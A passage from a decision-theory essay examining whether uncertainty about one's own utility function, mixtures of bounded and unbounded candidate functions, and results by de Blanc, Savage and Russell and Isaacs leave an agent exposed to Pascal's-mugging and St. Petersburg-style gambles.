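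For a version with a bound, suppose someone has tossed twenty fair coins out of sight. The agent values lives by L if all twenty fell heads and by B otherwise. The chance of twenty heads is one in 1,048,576, so this agent behaves almost exactly like one that maximises M. It values the gamble on 10^21 lives at about 954 and the ten sure lives at about 9.95, so it takes the gamble.

The arithmetic of the argument works for this agent, and L can be compared with B because the agent's own function fixes how much a life matters after twenty heads compared with any other result. But the agent isn't unsure whether its utility function is bounded. It knows its function is unbounded, so its willingness to gamble is no more surprising than that of an agent with L. Someone who starts out with bounded preferences and merely wonders about them need not have a function like this one. To show that they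 do, we would have to show that they already care about lives without limit in the cases where L is correct.

### Preferences that someone else might change

An agent might instead worry that its utility function is bounded now but won't stay that way. One forum author imagines a paperclip maximiser with bounded utility that doesn't care about staples or thumbtacks. A powerful being is about to hack into it and either make it want staples without limit and give it a great many, or make it hate thumbtacks without limit and surround it with them. Neither produces any paperclips, but the author thinks most people in the agent's position would prefer the staples.

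If this preference comes from caring whether one's future desires are satisfied, the being seems able to get around the bound. It can create a desire with no limit and then satisfy or frustrate it as much as it likes.

Whether this works depends on the agent's present utility function. Let V be the value of an outcome by the agent's current preferences, and W the degree to which the outcome satisfies the preferences it will have later. If the agent maximises the expected value of V + W, and W has no limit, its utility function was already unbounded before the change. If the agent ignores W, the being has nothing to offer it. The agent could also maximise the expected value of f(V + W), where f is a bounded function, so that even limitless satisfaction later has only limited value now. The author concedes that there is no strict logical objection to this but finds it counterintuitive, since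 the agent would give limited weight to experiences that will matter to it without limit when they happen.

The prospect of being changed therefore doesn't make the agent's present function uncertain. An agent with B that expects to wake up with L tomorrow has good reason to prevent the change. If 10,000 happy lives are secure, its future self would risk all of them for a two-in-a-million chance of ten billion. Under B, the secure lives are worth 999.95 units and the gamble is worth 0.002. The agent's later wants matter to it now only because they will affect what its future self does, unless it also cares about satisfying them for their own sake. It might be unsure whether it does or should care about them in that way, but that would be doubt about its present values.

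Adaptive utility excludes changes of this kind, because it treats the true preferences as fixed. In practice, it can be hard to tell a change in preferences from a change in beliefs about them. Houlding reports that Cyert and DeGroot explained passing fads as consumers revising their beliefs about what they like. He thinks it more likely that the consumers' tastes have changed.

### Not knowing how close the bound is

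People sometimes say they are unsure of their utility function when they are actually unsure how much of a good already exists. If happy lives count wherever and whenever they occur, and each additional one adds less value, as under B, then the value of helping people today seems to depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. A hundred happy lives add 95.2 units if there were none before them, but only 0.64 if there were already 5,000.

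This is doubt about the world. The agent knows that its function is B but doesn't know the population of Egypt, so it can average over the possible populations, as with any other unknown quantity. Its utility can't exceed 1000 whatever historians discover, so the mugger can't use a promise to exploit this ignorance the way he exploits a small credence in L.

For some bounded functions, the Egyptians make no difference to most choices. If m happy lives already exist and an option adds n more, then

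B(m + n) − B(m) = e^(−m/1000) × B(n)

A larger m shrinks the gains from every option by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. One forum user who was worried about Egypt hoped for a function with this property. The ranking stays the same even when the agent doesn't know m, as long as the number of past lives is unrelated to how the options turn out.

When there is a connection, the distant lives matter again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory gives strange results in such cases. Suppose there is a one-half chance that a distant galaxy contains 30,000 happy lives, and otherwise it contains none. The agent can't affect that galaxy, but it can choose between two projects in its own:

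- The long shot creates 30,000 happy lives with a probability of half a trillionth, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty.
- The safer project creates 30,000 trillion happy lives with a probability of one half, and succeeds exactly when the distant galaxy is inhabited.

An agent with B prefers the riskier project by a factor of about ten, even though the safer one creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. The safer project succeeds only when 30,000 people already exist elsewhere, and with that many people B is so close to its limit that even 30,000 trillion more lives add less than 10^−10 units.

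The number of people the agent thinks exist also affects how it responds to threats. Suppose a mugger threatens to kill everyone unless the agent sacrifices one person, and the agent is sure that the sacrifice would satisfy him. If there are 100 happy people, an agent with B gives in only if it thinks the threat has at least about a one in 105 chance of being real. With 10,000 people, losing one lowers utility so little that the agent gives in if the chance is about one in 22 million. With 30,000, it gives in even at 10^−16, the credence that Pascal gave his mugger. An agent that is certain of its bounded utility function can therefore still sacrifice someone to an absurd threat.

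## When does a mixture of utility functions have a bound?

Suppose the candidate utility functions share a scale, and the agent adds them up, weighting each by its credence in that function. Whether the agent's uncertainty is dangerous then depends on whether the sum is bounded.

In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, XiXiDu (2011) asked LessWrong readers how far to trust reasoning that recommends an action because of enormous implied stakes. The commenter jimrandomh answered that many such problems come from unbounded utilities, the assumption that utility is linear, or both. He recommended changing the utility function rather than the rules of evidence, because the rules are simple and rest on mathematics, while our utility functions are already complicated and poorly understood. Another commenter, MileyCyrus, objected that the bound might be much higher than the agent supposes,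 or might not exist.

In reply, jimrandomh proposed making the uncertainty part of the utility function. The agent averages its candidate utility functions, weighted by its credence in each, and the result is another utility function, which is the one that has to be bounded. Its bound may be higher than the one the agent first had in mind, but jimrandomh thought some bound was "not difficult to achieve". If the average has no bound, he added, the agent never really had a bounded utility function.

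The reply is right that the mixture is the function to examine, because an agent that maximises the expected value of a mixture treats that mixture as its utility function. A bound on the mixture therefore protects the agent just as a bound on B protects an agent that is certain its utility function is B, but not every mixture is bounded.

### Finitely many candidates

If an agent has finitely many candidates and all of them are bounded, the mixture is bounded too. Suppose candidate i never rises above bᵢ and the agent's credence in it is qᵢ. Then the mixture never rises above

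q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + … + qₘbₘ

The same sum with lower bounds in place of upper bounds gives a lower bound for the mixture. The mixture's upper bound is an average of the candidates' upper bounds, so it can't be higher than the highest of them.

It can still be very high. Take an agent with a credence of 0.999999 in B, whose limit is 1000, and one in a million in H, the version of B with a limit of 10^30. The mixture's limit is

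0.999999 × 1000 + 0.000001 × 10^30 ≈ 10^24

This satisfies jimrandomh's condition, but the agent would still give Bostrom's mugger its wallet. At Pascal's credence of 10^−16, a large enough promise is worth about 10^8 days to the agent, and the wallet is worth one day. The agent is sure to keep the wallet only if its limit is no more than about 10^16 days, which requires a credence in H of no more than about 10^−14.

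One unbounded candidate is enough to make the mixture unbounded, as L does in M. If the agent has credence q in L and none of its other candidates ever falls below zero, then for any number K, the mixture exceeds K once there are more than K/q lives.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, found the same pattern among theories about the value of populations. The value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being on the Total View and the average on the Average View. In a world of 100 people with a well-being of 50 each, adding n people with a well-being of 25 raises the total by 25n and lowers the average by less than 25. An agent with a credence of one in a million in the Total View and the rest in the Average View should oppose adding ten people or ten thousand, but the mixture favours adding them once n reaches about 999,900.

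Greaves and Ord show a similar effect in several kinds of choice, including whether to accept a higher risk of extinction in return for benefits to people alive now. As the populations at stake grow, the option the Total View prefers eventually has the higher expected moral value, however low the agent's credence in that view. Their rough calculations suggest that the populations in some real decisions may already be large enough for this to happen.

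The exception is when another candidate cancels the unbounded one. If the agent gives L and −L the same credence, their contributions sum to zero for every population, and only the other candidates matter. The two credences must match exactly. If the agent's credence in −L is higher by one in a billion, each life subtracts a billionth of a unit, so a trillion lives subtract 1000, which is as much as B could ever add. As the population grows further, the mixture falls without limit, so the agent becomes vulnerable to threats to create people.

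Critical Level views provide a less contrived example. On these views, an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some threshold, which is zero on the Total View. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to the Total View and to a view with a threshold of 10. An extra life with a well-being of 4 counts as +4 on the first view and −6 on the second, for an average of −1. Together, the two views act like a single view with a threshold of 5. Extra lives at exactly 5 add nothing to the sum, but at any other level, enough of them will push it past any limit, upwards or downwards. Greaves and Ord say that the view that prevails in large populations may be a Critical Level view other than the Total View when the agent takes several such views seriously.

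### Infinitely many bounded candidates

An agent could be certain that its utility function is bounded, if such certainty is permissible, without knowing the bound. It may then have infinitely many candidate utility functions, one for each possible bound, and their mixture can be unbounded even though every candidate is bounded.

For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let

uᵢ(n) = min(n, cᵢ)

Candidate i assigns one unit of value to each life up to a cap of cᵢ lives, and none to any further lives. The agent's credence in candidate i is 2^−i, so the credences add up to 1. No candidate assigns n lives a value greater than n, so the mixture assigns every population a finite value.

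Suppose the caps double each time, so that cᵢ = 2^i. The agent has a credence of one half in a cap of 2, one quarter in a cap of 4, and so on. It is more than 99.9 per cent sure that its cap is no higher than 1,024. To find the mixture's value at n = 2^k lives, we can split the candidates into two groups:

- Candidates 1 to k have reached their caps. Each contributes 2^−i × 2^i = 1, for a total of k.
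- The remaining candidates still count every life, so each values the population at 2^k. The agent's total credence in them is 2^−k, so together they contribute 1.

The mixture is therefore worth k + 1 at 2^k lives. It gains only one unit each time the population doubles, but it grows without bound.

If the caps are instead 1.5^i, with the same credences, candidate i can contribute at most 2^−i × 1.5^i = 0.75^i. Since 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3, the mixture never exceeds 3.

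| Happy lives | Mixture with caps 2^i | Mixture with caps 1.5^i |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 32 | 6 | 2.82 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 2.985 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 2.9999 |

In both cases the agent gives some credence to arbitrarily high caps, but the expected cap differs. The expected cap is the sum of all the caps, each multiplied by the agent's credence in it. It is 3 when the caps are 1.5^i, but infinite (1 + 1 + 1 + …) when they are 2^i. The second case is the St. Petersburg gamble with the agent's own limit, instead of a prize, as the uncertain quantity.

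More generally, if all the candidates are non-negative and never decrease as the same good increases, the mixture is bounded exactly when the expected cap is finite. The mixture can't exceed the expected cap, because no candidate exceeds its own cap, so a finite expected cap bounds the mixture. If the expected cap is infinite, the probability-weighted sum of the first k caps grows without limit as k increases. For any k, a large enough n brings the first k candidates as close as we like to their caps, and the rest contribute at least zero. The mixture therefore gets arbitrarily close to each of these sums or exceeds it, so it is unbounded.

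Agents with very similar doubts can get opposite results on this test. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in 10 chance that its cap is above 10, a one in 100 chance that it is above 100, and so on. Each further factor of ten adds at least 0.9 to the expected cap, so the mixture has no bound. If the chances are instead one in 11, one in 121 and so on, the expected cap is at most 100, so the mixture is bounded. Both agents are at least 99.9999% confident that their cap is below a million, so asking them how confident they are of that would not tell them apart in practice.

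The test applies only if the candidates all increase with the same good. For example, suppose an agent can have only one treasure from an endless list. Candidate i assigns treasure i a utility of 2^i and every other treasure 0. With credences of 2^−i, the expected cap is again infinite, but the mixture assigns every treasure a utility of exactly 1. The mixture stays bounded despite the large caps because no outcome has a high utility under more than one candidate.

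### Gambles that an unbounded mixture can't value

The mixture with doubling caps can cope with some gambles that defeat L. It values the St. Petersburg prize of 2^k lives at k + 1, so the gamble's expected utility is

2/2 + 3/4 + 4/8 + 5/16 + … = 3

But if the prizes are 2^(2^k) lives, the mixture values them at 2^k + 1. Each toss then adds slightly more than 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. Menger's method of raising the prizes works on any unbounded function, whether it is an agent's only candidate or a mixture of many. One offers a prize worth at least 2 with probability one half, a prize worth at least 4 with probability one quarter, a prize worth at least 8 with probability one eighth, and so on.

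Gambles with a single finite prize also remain a problem. Beckstead and Thomas give a short proof that unbounded value leads to recklessness. If the chance of winning is p, a prize worth more than 1/p times the sure thing makes the gamble better. For Pascal's mugger, p is 10^−16. If Pascal uses the mixture with doubling caps, the mugger must offer more than about 2^(10^16) days, a number with roughly three quadrillion digits. If he uses the mixture with caps of 1.5^i, one day is worth 1 and no number of days is worth more than 3, so no offer succeeds unless Pascal thinks it has at least a one in three chance of being genuine.

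An unbounded mixture is therefore safe only if the agent's beliefs rule out such gambles. In the same LessWrong thread, TheOtherDave suggested that whenever a mugger doubles his threat, the agent should at least halve the probability that he can carry it out. The mugger then gains nothing by raising the threat. But if the probability exactly halves each time, an agent with L that considers all the possible threats together faces another St. Petersburg gamble. The mixture with doubling caps gives a finite expected utility under that rule, but not under one where the probability halves only when the threat goes from 2^(2^k) to 2^(2^(k+1)).

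When the sums on the good and bad sides are both infinite, the total is undefined rather than infinite, because infinity minus infinity has no value in ordinary arithmetic.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that, for one natural way of assigning probabilities, every option is a gamble of this kind for an agent with an unbounded utility function.

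In the model, the world is an unknown function. The agent chooses a number, the world returns another number, and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. We can think of the returned number as the number of happy lives that results from the choice. The agent has already tried finitely many options and remembers the results. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, where a computable function is one that some program can calculate.
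2. The probabilities don't shrink too fast. Some program, given a hypothesis's place in a numbered list of programs, can calculate a positive number that is no greater than its probability. Giving the hypothesis at place i a probability of at least 2^−i would do.
3. The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded computable utility function meets this condition.

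Given these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried option does not converge. A bounded utility function always has convergent expectations, so a computable utility function has them for this agent if and only if it is bounded.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. For a given untried option, R(x) is the largest number that any of the first x programs returns, ignoring programs that never stop. No program can compute R, which resembles the Busy Beaver numbers. Those measure the most that a program of a given size can do before it stops.

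R overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Suppose it overtook some computable function only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function F that is always larger than R. The recursion theorem lets us write a program that uses its own place in the list, p, to calculate and return F(p). But R(p) must be at least as large as anything program p returns, so R(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F always being larger than R.

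De Blanc then turns each of these programs into a hypothesis about the world that matches everything the agent has observed so far. For an untried option, the hypothesis runs the original program to get a number m, then searches for an outcome whose utility is at least m in absolute value. The search always succeeds because the utility function is unbounded.

Along this sequence of hypotheses, utility grows as fast as R. By the second assumption, the probabilities can shrink only at a rate that some program can calculate, and R overtakes any such rate infinitely often. Each time it does, probability multiplied by utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many terms that large can't converge to a finite total.

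The theorem covers M, the original mixture of B and L, because M is computable and unbounded. It also covers the mixture with doubling caps, even though that function grows only with the number of doublings. Slow growth does not prevent this result, because R overtakes every computable function, including those a mugger would use to compensate for the slow growth.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and compares whole policies. If the agent's utility function is unbounded above in a way a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Further observation doesn't help, because the hypotheses that cause the problem predict everything the agent has seen, so updating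 never makes them less probable.

In this version, utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc regards this as perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perception of their family and friends instead of the people themselves. He thinks a more general argument might cover some other utility functions, but he doesn't give one. An agent could also fall outside the theorem by ruling out some computable worlds, or by having a utility function that no program can calculate.

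His example of such a function sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length has no upper limit, but an outcome with utility 1,000 needs a program of about 1,000 bits, and an agent whose probabilities halve with each extra bit will consider it extremely unlikely. Expected utility stays finite, so although the function is a poor model of anyone's values, it shows that unbounded utility alone doesn't guarantee divergence. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

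More recent work on the same kind of agent stays within that limit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using a prior over computable environments, to maximise utility functions other than reward. The paper proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to the utility. The agent also has only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Together, these conditions imply that the utility function is bounded. After some number of steps, nothing that happens later can change the utility by more than one unit. There are only finitely many histories of that length, so every possible utility is within one unit of one of finitely many values.

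### Whether a doubting agent meets the condition

The folding reply answers part of MileyCyrus's objection by showing that the possibility of higher limits, even infinitely many, doesn't by itself remove the protection. The true cap of the agent with caps of 1.5^i could exceed any given limit, but the agent still keeps its wallet whenever it thinks the mugger's offer has less than a one in three chance of being genuine.

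The reply is much weaker if there may be no limit at all. If the agent has any credence in L and nothing cancels it, the mixture is unbounded. jimrandomh says that such an agent never had a bounded utility function, which is true if the agent maximises the mixture. But MileyCyrus was arguing that an agent with good evidence for a bound could still be vulnerable, and describing the agent this way doesn't make it less vulnerable.

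A bounded mixture may also be hard to achieve even when every candidate is bounded. An agent's designer could choose credences that make the expected cap finite. But an agent that is really unsure of its cap needs credences that reflect its reasons for thinking one cap more likely than another, and those credences may not give a finite sum. If it favours caps with short descriptions, as with the priors that de Blanc studied, very large caps can still get too much credence. In some programming languages, 10^(10^10) can be written in ten characters. At eight bits a character, halving the credence for each bit leaves 2^−80, or about 10^−24. The cap multiplied by that credence still has almost ten billion digits, and there are infinitely many larger caps, some with descriptions nearly as short.

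Baker's amplified theories, which differ only in their stakes, raise the same difficulty for moral uncertainty. If a bounded theory has amplifications by 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the agent's credence must fall by more than a factor of ten at each step, at least in the long run, to keep the expected cap finite. A factor of eleven is enough, but exactly ten is not. It is hard to think of any evidence that would favour eleven over ten, and wanting the expected cap to be finite does not count as evidence.

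## Can an agent be certain that its utility function is bounded?

An agent that gave unbounded functions a credence of exactly zero would have no L in its mixture. The simplest version of the argument would then no longer apply to it, though it would still need a finite expected cap. In the 2011 discussion of Tim Freeman's offer, one participant said that anyone who claims to have a bounded utility function faces a dilemma. They either give some credence to its being unbounded, in which case de Blanc's theorem applies to them, or give that possibility a probability of zero, which regularity forbids.

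### Why people avoid credences of zero

The usual defence of regularity, and of the forum slogan that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives the credence an agent should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, Bayes' theorem keeps it at zero whatever the evidence is, so the agent can never come to believe H. If the agent instead starts with a credence of one in a trillion, evidence that is a trillion times more likely if H is true than if H is false raises that credence to about one half.

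Nobody can follow the slogan literally, because a contradiction must get a probability of zero, or the probabilities of a claim and its negation would not add up to 1. Regularity allows for this, since it covers only possible claims. Continuous quantities cause more trouble. If a dart lands at random on a line, the probability that it hits any particular point is zero, even though it must hit some point.

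The probability that a fair coin lands heads on all N tosses is 2^−N, so the probability that it lands heads forever is also zero. One participant pointed out that someone who sees every toss except the first ten, and sees only heads, should still raise their credence that all the tosses were heads from zero to 1/1,024. But this update requires infinitely many observations, and the evidence had a prior probability of zero.

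None of this justifies assigning zero probability to unbounded utility functions. Another participant observed that anyone can consider only countably many hypotheses, so each can have a positive probability, just as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive and add up to 1. The hypothesis that an agent's function is L therefore doesn't have to get probability zero, as it would if it were one point in a continuum of equally likely points. L has one of the shortest descriptions of any utility function, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses would give it more credence than most.

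### Zeros for infinite claims

The reader who gave zero credence to Freeman's power being unlimited thought that infinite claims should be treated differently. Someone who claims unlimited power is claiming to be able to grant at least 2 units, at least 4, at least 8, and so on without end. If the agent's credence in these claims shrinks towards zero, its credence in all of them together must be zero, as with the coin that always lands heads. The reader had no general rule for deciding which claims should get zero credence, but thought that the size of a gigantic promise makes it less credible.

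An agent could reason in the same way about its bound. Its utility function is unbounded only if it can exceed 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If the agent's credence that the function can exceed 10^k is 11^−k for every k, its credence that the function is unbounded is zero. But if its credence falls to one in a million and stays there as k grows, its credence that the function is unbounded is one in a million. The agent can't work out which pattern to adopt just from the fact that the claim involves infinity.

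Critics of the reader's proposal mentioned the claim that the universe is infinite, which also implies infinitely many finite claims. Yet a successful physical theory might entail it, and few people would rule it out in advance. Freeman recommended that people in practice give zero credence to his being a god, but he thought that a formal preference for simple hypotheses would not support doing so. A program for a world with an unlimited god could be shorter than one for a world where the god's power stops at some enormous figure, because the second program has to specify the figure. Similarly, B needs a figure for its limit, but L does not.

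So an agent needs a reason that counts specifically against unbounded utility functions to justify assigning zero probability to having one. The best candidate is a proof that no rational agent can have one. Given such a proof, "My preferences are rational and unbounded" would be closer to a contradiction than to an unlikely fact, and regularity would not require the agent to give it a positive probability.

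### How Savage's axioms imply a bound

In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) recounts how Peter Fishburn and Savage later discovered that these axioms imply that the utility function is bounded, which Savage hadn't foreseen. Kenneth Arrow found the same result for a similar system in 1971.

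To see why, suppose an agent with L satisfies the axioms. Let F be the St. Petersburg gamble, and let G be the same gamble, except that it pays four lives instead of two if the first toss lands heads.

1. G is better than F, because it never pays less and has an even chance of paying more.
2. F is better than any guaranteed number of lives. A version that pays nothing after the first n tosses is worth n lives, and F is better than this version for every n.
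3. One of Savage's axioms, known as P7, requires that if an act is at least as good as every outcome another act could yield, it is at least as good as the other act. G can yield only finite numbers of lives, and F is better than all of them. F is therefore at least as good as G, which contradicts the first step.

An agent with B avoids the contradiction at the second step. It values F at about 10.1, so F is worse than the 16 lives that G might yield.

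Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't require utility to be bounded, but their theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. An agent with L can satisfy all of their conditions, but the theorem doesn't determine how the agent ranks F and G. Similarly, Savage's axioms without P7 allow an unbounded utility function but don't guarantee that the agent ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes by their expected utility.

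One forum user argued that we should keep P7 and give up unbounded utility functions, because P7 is a plausible requirement on choices and it is hard to name any requirement of rationality that only an unbounded function could meet. The user added that practically every real choice has infinitely many possible outcomes, so a utility function that doesn't apply to such choices is nearly useless.

### Two St. Petersburg tickets

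*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives an argument that doesn't need all of Savage's system. It relies on what the paper calls the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into separate cases, each with a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in at least one, then it is better overall. Savage's sure-thing principle is essentially the same, but allows only finitely many cases.

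Lin, who values money linearly and is not averse to risk, is offered two St. Petersburg tickets, one red and one blue, each depending on its own coin. If the red coin first lands heads on the fourth toss, the red ticket pays $16. The blue ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she prefers blue. The same is true whichever toss ends the red game, so by the principle blue is better than red. But she can also divide the possibilities according to when the blue coin first lands heads. In each of those cases she prefers red, so by the principle red is better than blue. Her preferences therefore violate the principle.

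Russell and Isaacs show how this could cost her money. Lin owns the red ticket, and the owner of the blue one offers to swap and add $100. The journey costs only $50, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the blue ticket has won $16. Her red ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home without swapping. She would have turned back whatever the blue ticket had won, so the trip was certain to leave her $50 worse off. If her utility were bounded, the red ticket would have a finite value, and she would swap if the blue ticket had won enough.

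Planning ahead doesn't always help. In another version, the owner of the blue ticket will visit Lin, tell her what her red ticket has won, and then offer to swap tickets for $100. Lin knows that she will pay, whatever she hears. For now the two tickets seem equally good to her, so she would rather lose $50 than $100, and she pays the owner $50 to stay away. She could have kept both her ticket and her money by listening and then refusing to swap.

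People often defend Savage's principle with stories like these, in which someone who violates it takes a sure loss or pays to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone persuaded by those stories should also accept the infinite version. The only difference is that Lin learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers, and such questions are common. For example, a person about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything that might be outside.

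Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have argued that in infinite cases, a sure loss doesn't always show that an agent is irrational. When there are infinitely many strategies, each may be worse than some other, so the agent has to choose one that it could have improved on. They use this point to answer Vann McGee's 1999 argument that a series of bets can lead someone with unbounded utility into a sure loss. But Lin could have stayed at home, and no other strategy was certain to do better.

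They also suggest that Lin before the trip and Lin at the door are like two players who each act reasonably but together get a bad result. Russell and Isaacs reply that if this excuses Lin, it also excuses people who violate Savage's finite principle. The reply is convincing against anyone who uses stories of sure loss to support expected utility, but not against people who reject those stories in finite cases too.

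Even if the Countable Sure Thing Principle is a requirement of rationality, it doesn't exclude every dangerous candidate. Russell and Isaacs show that the principle is compatible with infinite utilities. An agent could value ordinary lives as B does and regard heaven as infinitely better than any number of them. This agent would never face Lin's difficulty, but would give up any number of lives for the slightest chance of heaven. Excluding this candidate requires a further axiom, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition.

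### Leaving some gambles unranked

Wakker blames a different part of Savage's system, the requirement that the agent can compare any two acts. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite expected utility, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank them all. His theorem keeps Savage's other axioms but applies only to acts with finite expected utility, and it allows utility to be unbounded.

An act qualifies if the agent can remove its largest prizes with an arbitrarily small loss of expected utility. Suppose a coin game pays k lives when the first head comes on toss k. Under L the game is worth two lives, and the prizes after the twentieth toss contribute only about 0.00002 lives to that total, so the game qualifies. The St. Petersburg gamble doesn't, because the prizes after the twentieth toss, or even the millionth, still have infinite expected utility. Since the agent doesn't have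 to rank F and G, the contradiction doesn't arise.

The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms that admit slightly more. It begins with acts that have finitely many outcomes and treats some infinite gambles as limits of these. The St. Petersburg gamble then has infinite utility, but a version in which every other prize is a loss has undefined utility. The post compares this to integration, where some functions have no integral over the whole real line, but this doesn't imply that there is a largest real number.

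Under these axioms, the St. Petersburg gamble has the same utility as a game that always pays one unit more. An agent that follows them is therefore indifferent to a certain gain, a drawback the author accepts. The author reports that a couple of journals rejected the paper setting out the system, but Wakker's published theorem already shows that one can relax Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility.

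A critic in the comments compared the proposal to solving a famous problem about voting by refusing to consider the elections that cause it. People who accept regularity give some credence to being offered the excluded gambles, and they can say what they would choose. The author replied that Savage excludes even more, because his axioms rule out a St. Petersburg gamble with prizes measured in utility. The critic preferred a system that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed. The author looked into it and found that it allows unbounded utility too, because it includes only the gambles that exist in the agent's world and doesn't let anyone construct new ones at will.

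It would be reasonable to leave out a gamble if the agent could never come to believe that the gamble was available. Some forum users defend unbounded utility on these grounds. Suppose an agent initially gives a probability of 2 × 3^−n to receiving 2^n lives, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under L, it expects four lives. Learning something that had a probability of e can multiply each of these probabilities by at most 1/e. To reach the St. Petersburg probabilities of 2^−n, they would have to be multiplied by 1.5^n / 2, which has no upper limit. No evidence with a positive probability could therefore convince the agent that it faced the gamble, and after learning evidence with probability e, it would expect at most 4/e lives.

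However, this agent must have given zero credence to the St. Petersburg offer from the start. With any credence q > 0 in the offer, its probability of receiving 2^n lives would have been at least q × 2^−n, which exceeds 2 × 3^−n for large enough n. This is awkward for anyone who insists on regularity, because regularity stops them from dismissing the gambles that make an unbounded utility function so hard to defend, as well as from being certain that their own is bounded.

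Paul Christiano has his own impossibility results about unbounded utility, but he has said that a more practical problem turned him against unbounded utility functions. He tried to work out how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, using a utility function proportional to population size, and couldn't get coherent answers.

### Doubt about an axiom

Savage's result shows only that an agent's utility function is bounded if its preferences satisfy the axioms. An agent can be almost certain that the proof is correct and still doubt that rationality requires the axioms. It is less clear whether this doubt gives the agent the credence in L that the argument requires.

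Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that rationality requires the Countable Sure Thing Principle. If it doesn't, unbounded functions may be permissible, but no agent is obliged to have one. Since an agent that is free to have L may still have B, its credence that it ought to follow L could be far below 1 per cent. It would still be vulnerable to a mugger who can keep raising the prize, but it needs some positive reason to think that L is its function, in addition to doubt about the argument against L.

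Even with such a reason, it is controversial whether the agent should treat uncertainty about an axiom like uncertainty about a coin toss. Baker cites William MacAskill and colleagues, who consider agents unsure whether to judge an act only by what it causes or also by what it is evidence for. They argue that such an agent should sometimes follow the view it finds less credible, because much more is at stake if that view is right. The same reasoning would favour L over B.

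*Utility need not be bounded* rejects this treatment. It argues that probabilities exist only within a theory of probability and utility, so it makes no sense to ask how probable the theory itself is. On this view, one can only study the theory and agree or disagree with it.

Baker describes another way to resist, which he calls hard externalism about decision theory. On this view, an agent that is unsure which decision theory is true should still follow the true one, and no further rule applies to agents that don't know which it is. If the true theory requires a bound, the agent should act on B despite its doubts. But someone who wants to maximise expected choiceworthiness can't say the same about morality, because an agent that should just follow the true moral theory has no reason to average over several. To accept hard externalism about decision theory, they would have to explain why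 doubt about morality calls for averaging and doubt about decision theory doesn't. Baker leaves this to future research.

It also matters which axiom the agent doubts. If it doubts the finite principles behind expected utility, it loses part of its reason for averaging over B and L. But if it doubts only the infinite principle, the Countable Sure Thing Principle, it can still use the finite ones to compare ten lives for certain with a tiny chance of 10^21 lives, since that gamble has only two outcomes. It can therefore still calculate with M, and will still take the gamble.

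### From rational agents to moral theories

Baker considers whether a proof about rational agents could also rule out unbounded moral theories. He calls a moral theory live if the agent includes it when calculating expected choiceworthiness, and sets out the argument like this:

1. Every live moral theory's choiceworthiness function is bounded if and only if every rational individual's utility function is bounded.
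2. Every rational individual's utility function is bounded.
3. Therefore, every live moral theory's choiceworthiness function is bounded.

Someone might accept the first premise because they think a moral theory tells people which utility function is fitting to have. If no rational person can have an unbounded utility function, it can't be fitting to have one. Baker isn't sure the premise is true but accepts it for the sake of argument.

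His first answer is that a morally uncertain agent can't rule out unbounded theories such as total welfarism, so if it accepts the first premise, it must doubt the second. This answer assumes that the agent is morally uncertain, so it won't persuade someone who thinks the theorems should remove that uncertainty. Such a person might say that total welfarism is attractive as a ranking of worlds but mistaken about risk. An agent can agree that more happy lives are always better and still value them as B does.

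Baker also argues that it seems rationally permissible to give every additional unit of some goods, such as happy days of life, the same value and to be neutral about risk in pursuing them. Anyone who does so has an unbounded utility function. But Lin treats money this way, and her story is meant to show that such preferences are irrational. The intuition that they are permissible can't settle the dispute, and Baker doesn't claim it does. He needs only to show that nobody can be certain of the second premise, and that is hard to deny given the disagreement over infinite choices and unranked gambles.

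### Excluding what one knows to be false

An agent might not need certainty. According to knowledge-first decision theory, an agent can ignore possibilities that it knows to be false, even if it gives them some credence. Pascal could then keep his wallet because he knows that the mugger has no magic powers. This differs from ignoring every possibility below some probability threshold, since the agent might not know that an improbable claim is false.

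Baker objects that we may doubt moral theories with enormous stakes, but it would be overconfident to claim to know that they are all false. Some theories forbid acts such as murder absolutely, and one natural way to represent this is to give murder infinitely negative choiceworthiness. Longtermists hold that many present choices matter enormously because they affect countless people in the future. These theories also lack a weakness of claims like the mugger's, which are usually much worse explanations of the evidence than ordinary alternatives, such as that he is lying.

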